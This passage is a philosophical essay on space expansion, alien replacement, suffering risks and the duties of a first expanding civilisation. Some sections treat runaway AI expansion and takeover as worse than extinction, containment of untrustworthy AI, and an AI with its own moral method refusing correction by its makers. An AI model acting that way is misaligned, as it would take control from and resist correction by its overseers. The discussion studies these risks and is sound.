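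Tomasik describes several ways expansion could increase suffering. Settlers might spread wild animals, most of which die young and painfully, to other planets. Scientists might simulate evolution or wars in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain. Large AI systems might contain *suffering subroutines*, parts that learn through something like pain and that the systems' owners keep because they are useful. Expansion could also prevent suffering, such as by rescuing wild animals on other worlds, but Tomasik expects the harm to be greater. Life on planets uses a tiny fraction of the energy of its stars, and a civilisation that used most of that energy could run vastly more minds. Unless very few of those minds suffered, total suffering would rise.

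Even a very good average might not satisfy someone who gives suffering priority. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* considers a future with $10^{35}$ happy individuals and $10^{25}$ unhappy ones. Only one in ten billion is unhappy, but that is still over a quadrillion times the number of people alive today. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik asks why we should start an expansion that will lead to countless experiences as bad as being buried alive, if we would not do that to one person in order to create new happy people.

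Magnus Vinding has written a book arguing that reducing suffering should take priority over other goals, and Tobias Baumann has stressed how much an expansion could multiply suffering even if no new kinds appeared. Both worry about a huge increase in the number of minds, which a few outposts and asteroid mines would not cause.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it finds that simply projecting today's world into space gives no clear answer. In its model, the result is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight.

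They therefore rely on an argument about what future people or machines will want. The values of these future agents could be *parallel* to those we would hold after careful reflection (they want the same things), *orthogonal* (they want things we are indifferent to) or *anti-parallel* (they want exactly what we think bad). Parallel values are fairly likely, since our descendants will have more time and knowledge for reflection. Orthogonal values are also likely, because there are so many possible goals. Exactly opposite values would be a strange coincidence. If some future agents deliberately create happy lives and hardly any deliberately create miserable ones, the balance should be positive.

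Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that side effects are the weak point of this argument. Factory farmers want cheap meat and have no wish to hurt animals, but they hurt billions of them. Future agents might treat digital minds as tools in the same way. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen also infers this danger from our record with animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that minds designed to be happy would contain far more happiness per unit of resources than neglected tools would contain suffering, so the happiness could outweigh the suffering even if far fewer resources went to the happy minds. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much a mind built for work would suffer, or how many such minds there would be.

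They give little weight to the hope that our descendants could stop if expansion turned out to be bad, because people wise enough to stop would probably have expanded fairly well anyway, while a cruel or indifferent civilisation would carry on. They judge expansion positive on most views that put welfare first, but negative on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that this conclusion isn't robust. In another response, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues argued that preventing extinction could do more harm than good on average.

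The chance that others might replace us brings optimists and pessimists closer together. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that our considered values probably depend partly on human biology and culture, so others would probably do worse by our standards. That should make pessimists more concerned about extinction. The effect on optimists depends on whether the alternative would be bad or merely less good.

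Tomasik worked through the pessimists' case. Suppose that an expansion guided by human compassion is worth −0.5 and any other expansion is worth −1. If there is an even chance that compassion loses control on Earth, ours is worth −0.75 on average. Expanding is then better than staying at home if the chance that others would come is above 75 percent. Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident. With Riché's recovered share of 84 percent in place of that chance, however, the loss from our absence is

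$$-0.75-0.84\times(-1)=0.09$$

By Tomasik's own illustrative numbers, a pessimist who accepts Riché's estimate should slightly prefer that we expand.

The result depends heavily on how harmful a runaway AI would be. If aliens lose control of their AIs as often as we do, and a runaway AI's expansion is worth $H$, the threshold becomes $(H-0.5)/(H-1)$. At a recovered share of 84 percent, expanding is better only if $H$ is above about −2.1, that is, if a runaway AI does at most about twice as much harm as an uncompassionate alien civilisation. Causal reasoners with a recovered share near zero should still prefer that nobody leaves Earth. Tomasik advises people who share his worries to accept expansion in return for stronger protection against suffering, rather than fight space enthusiasts.

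### Why a runaway AI could be worse than extinction

If a pandemic killed everyone, the galaxies would remain open to other civilizations, but an AI that killed everyone and then expanded would take those galaxies. If its goals were worthless, such as making as many paperclips as possible, it would prevent whatever value the other civilizations would have created there.

*Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, an essay on comparing existential risks, makes this case for giving AI more attention than nanotechnology or engineered diseases. To see how much it matters, let $A$ be the value of the AI's expansion per unit of resources. The AI is worse than plain extinction if

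$$A<rW$$

With $V$ and $W$ both at 1, $A$ at zero and $r$ at 0.84, the loss is 0.16 from extinction and 1 from the AI's expansion, about six times as much. A reply to the essay used Finnveden's rounded figure of 70 percent for $r$ and got a ratio of about three. If worthless AIs also ran half of all alien expansions, $W$ would fall to 0.5 and the ratio, with $r$ at 0.84, would fall to 1.7. If nobody else would expand into the space, the two disasters would be equally bad for the distant future.

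The comparison reverses if alien expansions would be bad. With $W$ at −1, a worthless AI would be better than extinction, because it would keep the aliens out. But Tomasik expects even a paperclip-making AI to need scientists, engineers and maintenance robots, some of which might be able to suffer. It might also experiment on living creatures. Its expansion could then be worse than the aliens' would have been.

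Not every AI disaster would lead to an expansion. As in Garrett's filter, an AI might destroy humanity while it still depended on people. Riché adds that an AI might have no interest in its own survival, especially if its developers had trained it that way. Such disasters would leave the galaxies as open as a pandemic would.

Tabarrok's advice to gamble on AI therefore does not follow from his argument. If aliens would replace us, risking our extinction becomes less frightening, but risking a runaway AI expansion does not, because the aliens would also lose their chance to expand.

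### Preventing extinction or shaping what AI values

Riché estimated what this means for priorities. Let $S$ be the chance that an expansion leaves Earth, $a$ the chance that such an expansion has good values, and $C$ the value others would create if none left. A good expansion counts as 1 and a bad one as zero, so the expected value is

$$U=S\,a+(1-S)\,C$$

In his optimistic scenario, there is a 50 percent chance that AI ends up with good values and expands. If it ends up with bad values, it expands half the time. That makes $S$ 75 percent and $a$ two-thirds. Riché multiplies the recovered share of 84 percent by his similarity figure of 90 percent and rounds the result to 75 percent, so $C$ is three-quarters of two-thirds, or 0.5. Making an expansion more likely is worth $a-C$, or 0.17, per unit of probability. If nobody would replace us, it would be worth 0.67.

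The table shows how much the same effort would achieve in four kinds of work. Riché assumes that a given effort changes a probability $p$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, so probabilities near zero or one are hard to change.

| Work | If nobody would replace us | If others would recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction by nuclear or biological weapons | 0.12 | 0.03 |
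| Keeping an AI with bad values from expanding | 0 | 0.12 |
| Improving the values of an AI that will expand | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Half on making expansion likelier, half on improving its values | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Riché thinks the last row roughly describes what AI safety researchers do now. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests they shift towards improving the values of whatever does expand. He also speculates that some safety work could do harm. For example, methods for containing an untrustworthy AI might mostly save civilisations that are bad at giving AI good values, and those civilisations might then expand badly.

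Improving an AI's values ranks first in both columns, so this part of the conclusion does not depend on aliens. But the table leaves out how hard each task is. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that we know of specific threats to survival this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them, whereas changing the values of a civilisation millions of years from now is much harder. If competition erodes values, as Buhler fears, even successful changes might not last. Tomasik, by contrast, argues in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* (2013) that values seem easier to change than humanity's chance of survival, and that fewer people are working on them.

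The answer probably depends on whether values become fixed soon. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that people alive today may see events that make some values or institutions effectively permanent. If an AI takes part in such an event and then expands, small differences in what its designers taught it could matter for billions of years. If no such event occurs, later generations will have many chances to undo what we do, and their survival becomes relatively more important.

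Preventing disasters on Earth also has benefits beyond avoiding extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might build AI in a poorer, more hostile world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of avoiding such setbacks is half as large as that of avoiding extinction. The prospect of aliens expanding in our place if we died out would not reduce this benefit, because a damaged civilisation that recovered could still expand, with worse values than it would otherwise have had.

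Of the options, keeping a badly directed AI at home is the one whose value depends most on who else is out there. Riché suggests first training an AI towards goals that would do little damage if its designers lost control, and giving it more ambitious goals only after they had shown they could correct it. This precaution is worthwhile even in an empty universe if a badly directed AI would otherwise fill space with suffering. But if the AI's expansion would merely be worthless, the precaution helps the distant future only if somebody better would eventually expand in its place.

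## What responsibilities do authors derive from being first?

Max Tegmark guesses that nobody else in the observable universe has built telescopes. If he is right, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, it puts "a lot of responsibility on our shoulders". He thinks it is wiser to act as if everything might depend on us. In his view, people who think a nuclear war or even extinction would matter less because other life forms could come to the rescue, as in *Star Trek*, have a false sense of security. He makes the same case in his book *Life 3.0* (2017).

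Other authors base the duty on how permanent an expansion would be, or on how much power people already have. The basis matters because some of these reasons would still apply if there were other civilisations nearby.

### Losing the only thing of value

The argument from uniqueness has five premises:

1. Life on Earth has great value, and so would the future that could grow out of it.
2. Nothing else of comparable value exists, or ever will, in the part of the universe that we can affect.
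3. If humanity and its successors died out, that value would be gone for good.
4. People alive now can make this loss more or less likely.
5. Anyone who can prevent such a loss at a bearable cost ought to do so.

People alive now therefore ought to protect humanity's survival. Tegmark does not need to be certain of the second premise, since preventing nuclear war would be worthwhile even if the galaxy were full of life.

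In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives our possible uniqueness as one of several reasons to protect humanity, along with the people alive now, the generations that could follow, and what we owe to those who came before us. He also cares whether anyone else can act on moral reasons. If a distant planet had animals but no people, we would not be the only life in the universe, but we would still be the only ones who could ever protect those animals from harm. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* found Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete.

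### Kahane on being alone

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) argues in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* that we might be the most important thing there is. Many people feel that nothing we do matters because the universe is so large and we are so small, but he argues that this feeling rests on a mistake about size.

He separates value from significance. Pain is equally bad in a small universe and in an infinite one, so the size of our surroundings cannot change its value. Significance is how much attention something deserves, which depends on what else of value is in view. A stain on your suit stops mattering when you witness a terrible accident. Similarly, someone in agony is less significant among rows of other sufferers, but a lone sufferer is just as significant in a vast empty hall as in a cupboard.

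As far as we know, there is nobody else in the universe. Kahane argues that if we have value, nobody else like us exists, and nothing else has value of its own, then we are the only thing that matters in the universe as a whole. He considers the objection that mountains and canyons might be valuable even if nobody sees them. Trillions of canyons on other planets could then outweigh all life on Earth, but he finds it absurd to feel insignificant for that reason.

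If other animals also have value, the argument on its own shows only that life on Earth is significant. To give humans a special place, Kahane adds that most people think intelligence brings a further kind of value, or at least a greater capacity for well-being. Even those who disagree can accept that the fate of other species depends largely on what humans do.

He also thinks rarity adds value, as it does for the fragments of an ancient statue when few others survive. If other civilisations exist, there are probably very many of them, and our significance would be "massively diluted". In *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, the philosopher John Danaher (2013) accepts that scale does not reduce intrinsic value and calls this analysis of significance novel.

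Being alone in Kahane's sense differs from being first to expand. A civilisation in Andromeda that never left home would take away much of our significance, but we could still be the first to expand. Civilisations too far away to exchange signals with us would also take away much of our significance, because his standpoint includes them. In an infinite universe, we might be one of endlessly many civilisations and still be the only one able to reach several billion galaxies.

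His argument also does not require anyone to leave Earth. He denies that we must make a lasting mark on the universe to be significant, and says that even a supernova is insignificant if it makes no difference to anything of value. He grants that more power to affect what matters would make us even more significant. A first expansion would bring a great deal of that power.

### From significance to duty

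Kahane concludes that being alone would be "a burden, a great responsibility" and would make our survival cosmically urgent. He gives little argument for this conclusion, and one of his own examples shows that it needs more. He writes that in a universe otherwise without consciousness, even a glimmer of snail-like sentience would be precious. Such a snail would have immense cosmic significance but no duties, because only someone who can understand their position and act on it can have a duty.

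Humans can do both, but it is less clear that being alone gives us a stronger duty to survive. Kahane holds that the deaths of eight billion people would be just as bad in a crowded universe, though less significant because other beings would compete for attention. However, nobody on Earth can help a civilisation ten billion light years away, so it takes none of our attention from problems at home. Similarly, a doctor on a remote island has just as much reason to treat her ten patients even if hospitals elsewhere treat millions.

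Rarity might strengthen the duty, but it seems to matter less for people than for statues, since few would say that a murder in a nearly empty country is worse than one in a city.

Whether anyone else could take our place matters more. If you are alone on a beach and see a child drowning, you have to help. If ten strong swimmers are beside you, somebody still has to help, but the child may be fine even if you do nothing. For galaxies, the recovered share measures how far others could stand in for us. This argument from uniqueness to duty requires only that we be hard to replace, even if we are not the most important thing in the cosmos.

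### A beginning that nobody can undo

Even a civilisation with many neighbours could do something irreversible. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this danger in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. With some help from MacAskill's later essays, their argument runs as follows:

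1. Soon after industry spreads beyond Earth, somebody will be able to send probes to a large part of the reachable universe.
2. Whoever settles a star system first can probably keep it.
3. The first settlers can make their values and institutions last.
4. A few early decisions could therefore determine who holds most of the resources that anyone will ever use, and for what purpose.
5. Nobody should make decisions like that carelessly, or on behalf of everyone else without their agreement.

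MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, as Armstrong and Sandberg do, that the Sun could easily supply the energy for the launches in the first premise. On the second premise, they think a star system would be comparatively easy to defend, so the first division of the stars could last indefinitely.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill defends the third premise. A government could have an AI enforce a constitution and keep copies of that AI in many places. Later versions might drift, so the government would periodically reload the original and check them against it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Rulers could also live indefinitely, or exist as software that copies itself. Whoever designed the next generation of minds could choose their values, so a dictator might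 not need secret police.

MacAskill thinks history could settle into a lasting state, even if no regime or moral code has lasted for long so far. He compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot. Death, new inventions and foreign rivals have all caused change, and he thinks technology could remove each of them. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and he says he is not confident that such events will occur.

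The third premise is the weakest over long distances. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that one power could dominate space permanently, given radiation and the difficulty of sending energy and data between planets. The argument does not depend on a single ruler, because a permanent division among thousands of owners would be just as hard to reverse. Copying faults and competition are a bigger problem for it, since they could change the settlers' values in each galaxy separately. The founders would then have less control over what happened there, but the galaxies would still belong only to their successors.

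### Duty from power

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that our responsibility has to extend as far as our power does. Earlier moral philosophers, he said, mostly considered acts whose effects were close in place and time, but modern technology can damage the whole living world and the lives of distant generations.

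His model of responsibility is a parent with a newborn. The child has worth, cannot survive alone, and depends on what the parent does. These facts are enough to make the parent responsible, without any promise or hope of reward. If the future of billions of galaxies depended on people now alive, the same reasoning would seem to make them responsible for it.

But the inhabitants of those galaxies, unlike the newborn, do not exist. Jonas replied that we have a duty to ensure that human beings exist, which we do not owe to any particular future person. That supports a duty to survive, but not a duty to fill the universe. He also wanted people to give predictions of disaster more weight than promises of bliss, and held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. Someone who followed his advice would be very reluctant to launch anything that could not be called back.

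Ord worries that our power has outgrown our judgment. *Ord on the precipice that faces us* quotes a passage of *The Precipice* in which he writes that humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He calls this imbalance unsustainable and expects that within a few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect its potential or, in all likelihood, lose it. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, an interview on the website Edge, he asks what only our generation or our children's can do to protect "this seed of humanity". On this view, the present generation has to hand over a world in which wiser people can decide what the galaxies are for, but need not decide that itself.

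An argument from power cannot give everyone the same duty, because people's power varies widely. A farmer in Peru has almost no influence over what AI companies build, while the directors of those companies have a great deal. Kahane makes a related point about significance, that even if humanity is the most important thing in the universe, each of us is one of billions. Spreading power among many people does not remove the duty, though. *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control*, an essay on a web forum, argues that a course of events that feels unstoppable does not excuse any company or country, because it consists of individual decisions.

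### What the duties would require

All three arguments support trying to survive, which in practice means reducing the risks of nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI that escapes human control. The argument from irreversibility also implies that we should not give an expansion bad values, decide its course without others' consent, or close off options before we have to.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI developers should try to give their systems good values, as well as making them easy to correct and hard to misuse. If people lost control of an AI that cared somewhat about them, it might leave them a flourishing Earth and take only the resources beyond the solar system. Its values would also determine whether it used those resources for something worthwhile, worthless or horrific.

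MacAskill would rather give AI a good method for revising its moral views than a fixed list of them, because a slightly wrong method may correct itself, while an AI with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. However, he doubts that companies will do this, because they want products that make predictable judgments and avoid controversy. An AI that works out its own moral conclusions might also refuse correction when it disagrees with its makers, so this approach may improve the chance of good values but increase the risk of losing control of the AI.

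To keep options open, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

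### Who would own the galaxies?

If nobody makes rules in advance, MacAskill expects "seizers keepers", meaning that whichever country or company takes a resource first will keep it. This could affect life on Earth long before anyone reached another star. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare seizing resources in this way to the expansion of Russia, which grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons. A country that captured much of the Sun's energy could have a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth. It could dominate every other country without attacking any of them or making them poorer.

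They propose limits on what countries and companies may take, ranging from widely shared norms to United Nations approval or outright bans. The limits could begin only when needed, for instance when the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. They suggest requiring a high degree of international consensus for missions beyond the solar system. MacAskill would also consider allowing missions that inspectors had verified to be purely scientific.

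There is some reason to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that countries would probably make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Rivals may also find it easier to agree before any of them knows who will win, since the winner would have little reason to share. If the United States and China each care more about avoiding total defeat than about total victory, both should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of everything to a 20 percent chance of getting everything.

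Even if people agreed to share the galaxies, they would still have to decide how. Ord counts 20 billion reachable galaxies, so dividing them equally among everyone alive would give each person about two and a half. MacAskill asks whether future generations and digital minds should get shares too, how much space to leave as a nature reserve, and whether owners should be allowed to create beings that suffer terribly. He says he has no good answers, which is partly why he wants the first rules to be temporary.

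The proposal for consensus has weaknesses. If every government had a veto, one of them could keep humanity at home forever, which would also be deciding for everybody else. If a few powerful states decided, the rest of the world would have little say. Any agreement would also have to stop every unauthorised launch, even of the small probes that Ivliev describes.

### Must we create happy beings?

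Many people think we have no duty to have children, even if the children would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. If he is right, leaving the galaxies empty wrongs nobody, because the people who might have lived there never exist.

This objection greatly weakens the argument from uniqueness but doesn't defeat it. Extinction would still kill everyone alive. Most people who see no duty to create happy lives also think it wrong to create miserable ones, so they still have a reason to prevent an expansion full of suffering.

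People who deny that happy lives are worth adding will find it hard to explain why a good expansion would be better than a mediocre one. Different founders would lead to different inhabitants, so nobody in the mediocre future could complain that they would have been better off in the good one. Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. Someone who agrees with him can value a better future for its own sake, but may then find it harder to deny that adding happy lives is good.

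A duty to the future also raises the question of what we may do to people now. *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control* warns that an imagined utopia can make today's harms seem acceptable, and cites Immanuel Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as a means. The rule forbids some ways of pursuing a great future, such as exposing everybody to a dangerous technology without their consent, but it still allows us to protect that future by preventing a war.

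### Is expansion itself the danger?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that going into space has already made us less safe. Long-range nuclear missiles, which travel through space, can destroy any city within half an hour. If people learn to steer asteroids away from Earth, they will also know how to steer them towards it. Settlements on other worlds could become hostile, and could be much harder to deal with than a rival country. Deudney would use space to protect the Earth, for example through monitoring and arms control, and postpone or abandon large-scale settlement.

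The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers around different stars would evolve into different species with different technologies and beliefs. They would be too far apart for a common government to keep the peace, so each would have reason to fear the others and to strike first. Torres expects this to cause constant conflict and enormous suffering.

That conclusion depends on whether attack or defence is easier between stars. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that defenders have the advantage, neighbours would gain little from striking first, but nobody could easily stop a settlement from torturing its own inhabitants. If attackers have the advantage, Torres's fear of war is more plausible, but the first division of the stars would not be permanent, so the argument from irreversibility would lose one of its premises.

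Deudney and Torres dispute that expanding is a good use of our position, but their own arguments imply that the first civilisation able to expand has a duty to be careful. In the near term, they and MacAskill would agree that nobody should launch settlers without much more thought. Making restraint last is harder. A ban on expansion would have to hold for every group in every century, and a government strong enough to enforce it might become the permanent autocracy that MacAskill wants to prevent.

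### How much is survival worth?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the claim that reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value. According to *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of his work, he argues that the more dangerous the world is, the less likely we are to have a long future, and that removing one danger leaves all the others.

A simple model shows how strong this point is. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth $v$, and that the chance of extinction in every century is $r$. The expected value of the future is then

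$$v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+v(1-r)^3+\dots=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If people reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction $f$, the chance of surviving it rises from $1-r$ to $1-r+fr$, and the gain is

$$\frac{v(1-r+fr)}{r}-\frac{v(1-r)}{r}=fv$$

The answer does not depend on the risk $r$. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.2 percent, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

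Expansion would make later centuries more valuable, but that alone would not make reducing risk enormously valuable. If the value of each century grew with the cube of time, as the volume of an expanding sphere does, and the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, the same one-tenth cut in this century's risk would be worth about 60 times the value of the first century.

Defenders of astronomical value therefore need the risk to fall. They often say that we are living through a "time of perils", after which humanity will be much safer. If the risk is $r$ this century and $s$ in every later one, the gain becomes

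$$\frac{f\,r\,v}{s}$$

With $r$ at 20 percent, $f$ at a tenth and $s$ at one in a million, this is worth 20,000 centuries.

Space settlement is one reason to expect such a fall. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 percent chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about one in ten million. But their fates might not be independent, because a war between settlements or a hostile AI could spread from one to the next. Deudney and Torres fear these dangers. If shared dangers kept the risk at 1 percent per century, the gain in the example would be only two centuries.

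Once the expansion of space has cut groups of galaxies off from one another, only a danger carried from the start could destroy the civilisations in all of them, such as a flaw in every copy of the AI that founded them. So Thorstad's objection is strongest against the value of surviving one more century on a single dangerous planet, and weakest against a civilisation that has already spread safely between galaxies. We don't know how likely we are to get from the first situation to the second.

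### Can a tiny chance create an obligation?

Suppose there is one chance in ten that machines can settle other galaxies, one in ten that nobody else would settle them if we did not, and one in a hundred that humanity would do it if it survived. Suppose your work has one chance in a million of preventing extinction. Multiplying these gives one chance in ten billion that your work will lead to the settlement of the reachable universe. If that universe contains 20 billion galaxies, your work would add two settled galaxies on average, which would outweigh anything you could do for people alive today.

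Many philosophers distrust this kind of reasoning. If a small enough chance of a large enough reward could create an obligation, anyone could control you by promising absurdly large rewards. One response is to ignore chances below some threshold, but then the result depends on whether we measure each person's chance or the group's. If 10,000 people together reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each reduces it by one in a million on average. The group's work then adds a one in a million chance of filling the universe, and each person's average share of that is one in ten billion. Engineers who design dams and aircraft take one in a million chances seriously.

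The case for preventing extinction also doesn't need to rely on galaxies. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an *existential catastrophe*, one that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years. Even if the true chance is a hundred times smaller, governments have ample reason to act for the sake of people alive now. The tiny chances matter when someone uses distant galaxies to justify neglecting other duties, and it is most reasonable to distrust them then.

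### If somebody else is ahead of us

MacAskill thinks we may well be replaceable. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, the chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation is more than 50 percent. If none did, there would still be about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50 percent, the chance that somebody would replace us is 75 percent. If they did as well as we would, preventing human extinction would be worth only a quarter as much to the distant future as it would be if nobody would replace us.

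His figure for other species is doubtful if intelligence needs another hard step. If the chance is 1 percent instead of 50, the value of preventing extinction falls by about half. In either case, we would still have a duty to survive, though a weaker one, and we would owe the same to the people who would die.

The duty not to spread bad values depends less on being first. If others were on their way, we would have fewer galaxies to ruin, but each galaxy a bad expansion took might otherwise have gone to someone with better values.

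The duty to decide fairly hardly depends on whether aliens exist. A company that seized most of the Sun's energy could dominate everyone on Earth in either case. Rules for asteroids, solar power and launches from the solar system would therefore be worth having even if many other civilisations had started expanding before us.

Keeping options open is different, because we can only keep options we have. If an older civilisation already controlled our region, as the zoo hypothesis supposes, it could overrule whatever we decided about other stars. We would then be responsible for what we did on Earth and for whatever else that civilisation allowed us to do.

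## What would a first expansion owe to civilisations that come later?

The galaxies within our reach may hold no civilisations today, but some of their planets could still produce one. Settlers who took those planets apart, or captured the light that warms them, would prevent that. Hanson and colleagues rely on this blocking in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* to explain why we appeared so early. If an expansion from Earth goes first, its settlers will be the ones who prevent later civilisations from appearing.

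Imagine a region of space where, if everybody left it alone, one new civilisation would appear every 500 million years. Over 10 billion years that makes 20. An AI from Earth arrives now and uses the whole region. It seems to have prevented 20 civilisations, but some of those might have expanded and blocked the rest. Suppose that each has a chance $q$ of expanding, and that an expander fills the region before the next civilisation is due. Without the AI, the average number to appear would have been

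$$1+(1-q)+(1-q)^2+\dots+(1-q)^{19}=\frac{1-(1-q)^{20}}{q}$$

If one in a hundred later civilisations would expand, the AI has prevented about 18 civilisations. If one in four would, it has prevented four. If all of them would, it has prevented only one, because that one would have blocked the other 19 anyway.

### Does preventing a civilisation wrong anybody?

The members of later civilisations don't exist yet, and if the AI takes the region, they never will. Jan Narveson holds that we have no duty to create happy people. On his view, preventing these civilisations from arising has no victims, and neither does leaving the galaxies empty.

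One reply is that blocking these civilisations is worse than failing to create them, because they would have arisen without our help. But contraception also prevents people who would otherwise have existed, and few think it wrongs them. Forced sterilisation is a terrible wrong to the person who wanted children, not to the children they would have had. Similarly, settlers who destroyed a living planet would harm the animals already there. Destroying a planet that had only microbes would harm nobody, even if a civilisation would later have evolved from them.

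The other side holds that good lives make the universe better, whether or not anybody has a claim to them. On this view, the AI's own population is a gain to weigh against the loss of the missing civilisations. That population could use the region from the start, whereas the newcomers would arrive over billions of years and might never leave their home planets. Taking everything would therefore produce more total welfare if the settlers have good lives. The newcomers' case is stronger if the settlers have no experiences, or if variety is valuable in itself, so that 20 separate histories are better than one larger one.

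The same rule about how much merely possible people count has to apply to both settlers and later civilisations. Anyone who defends expansion by pointing to the trillions of people who might live in other galaxies cannot dismiss later civilisations as merely possible, because those trillions are merely possible too.

Leaving newcomers too little is different from preventing them from existing. Suppose the AI spares the planets but uses up everything else, and a civilisation appears 500 million years later with no building materials beyond its own world. Its members exist, so they can complain, just as a child can complain about poison somebody buried before she was born. On Narveson's view, the AI could have avoided the complaint by preventing them from existing at all. That conclusion is hard to accept if their lives are worth living.

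### What could the first civilisation leave?

The table compares policies for the imagined region, assuming that all 20 newcomers would appear.

| Policy | Share of the region given up | What newcomers get |
|---|---|---|
| Take everything | None | Nothing |
| Leave reserves 100 light years in radius around planets with animals | About 0.001% | A home and some 10,000 nearby star systems |
| Develop only an eighth | 87.5% | Most of the region, if nobody else takes it |
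| Hold 1% in trust for each newcomer | 20% | A modest territory |
| Hold equal shares in trust | 95% | As much as the first civilisation keeps |
| Help newcomers when they appear | Depends on the help | Whatever the first civilisation decides |

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), Baum and Owe propose something close to the first policy. They would preserve Earth and its surroundings for the life that exists here, and use the rest of the cosmos to create as much moral value as possible. Sparing one solar system gives up almost none of the cosmos, and sparing other inhabited systems would also give up little if they are rare.

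The figure for reserves assumes that one star in a billion has a planet with animals, which gives 100 such planets in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. But surveyors who looked for animals would have passed over Earth for roughly seven-eighths of its history, because animals appeared so late. If they instead protected every planet that might someday develop complex life, and one star in a thousand had such a planet, the reserves would overlap and leave almost nothing to settle. Smaller reserves would solve that problem, but a newcomer left with only its own star could never become an expanding civilisation.

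Elvis and Milligan (2019) proposed the one-eighth rule in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* They want to protect future humans from running out of resources, and don't discuss later civilisations. An industry that uses an eighth of what exists is three doublings from using everything. If its use doubles every 20 years, it has 60 years left, which may be too little time to change course. Elvis and Milligan therefore want people to agree on the limit before anybody depends on exceeding it.

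The rule is also meant to be flexible. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* describes how a growing population on Mars might need more than an eighth of the planet, in which case part of the asteroid belt could be protected instead. Such a swap might work for ore or scenery, but it would not help a species evolving on the planet that lost its protection.

Holding resources in trust for later civilisations might require less sacrifice than it seems. The reasoning behind the aestivation hypothesis, which Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic developed, suggests that fuel saved for a colder universe would be more useful to newcomers. But to stop stars from burning that fuel, the trustee would have to dismantle them or keep gas from forming new ones, which would destroy places where newcomers could evolve. So it would need to leave some planets and their stars alone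 and store fuel elsewhere. It would also be a poor judge of which planets were promising, because it would benefit whenever a newcomer failed to appear.

Help could mean deflecting asteroids, sharing knowledge or giving up territory. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, the AI researcher Nate Soares suspects that meeting aliens would be good for humans even if it left us with less space. One reader replied that whoever controlled the whole region could simulate the evolution of new species and give them a large share of it, which seemed better than accepting whichever neighbours happened to exist. The reader thought we would owe the new species something for having created them. This plan would give the region's owner more options, but the new species would depend entirely on the generosity of someone who had already decided which species should exist.

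### Would settlers keep a promise of restraint?

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives an economic reason to doubt it. In its model, settlers send out "seeds", which land at stars, build colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed stars, so each goes to whoever arrives first.

Suppose that a colony launches $N$ seeds and needs to launch $A$ for one to survive the journey. If each journey covers a distance $x$, and $T$ years pass between one landing and the next, the lineage advances at an average speed of $x/T$. The settlers who end up at the front are those whose behaviour solves

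$$\max \frac{x}{T}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{N}{A}\ge 1$$

At a stable front, each colony has exactly one surviving successor on average. If colonies averaged more than one, a rival could pull ahead by launching a little earlier and producing fewer successors. The settlers need not have started out greedy, because the more patient ones fall behind.

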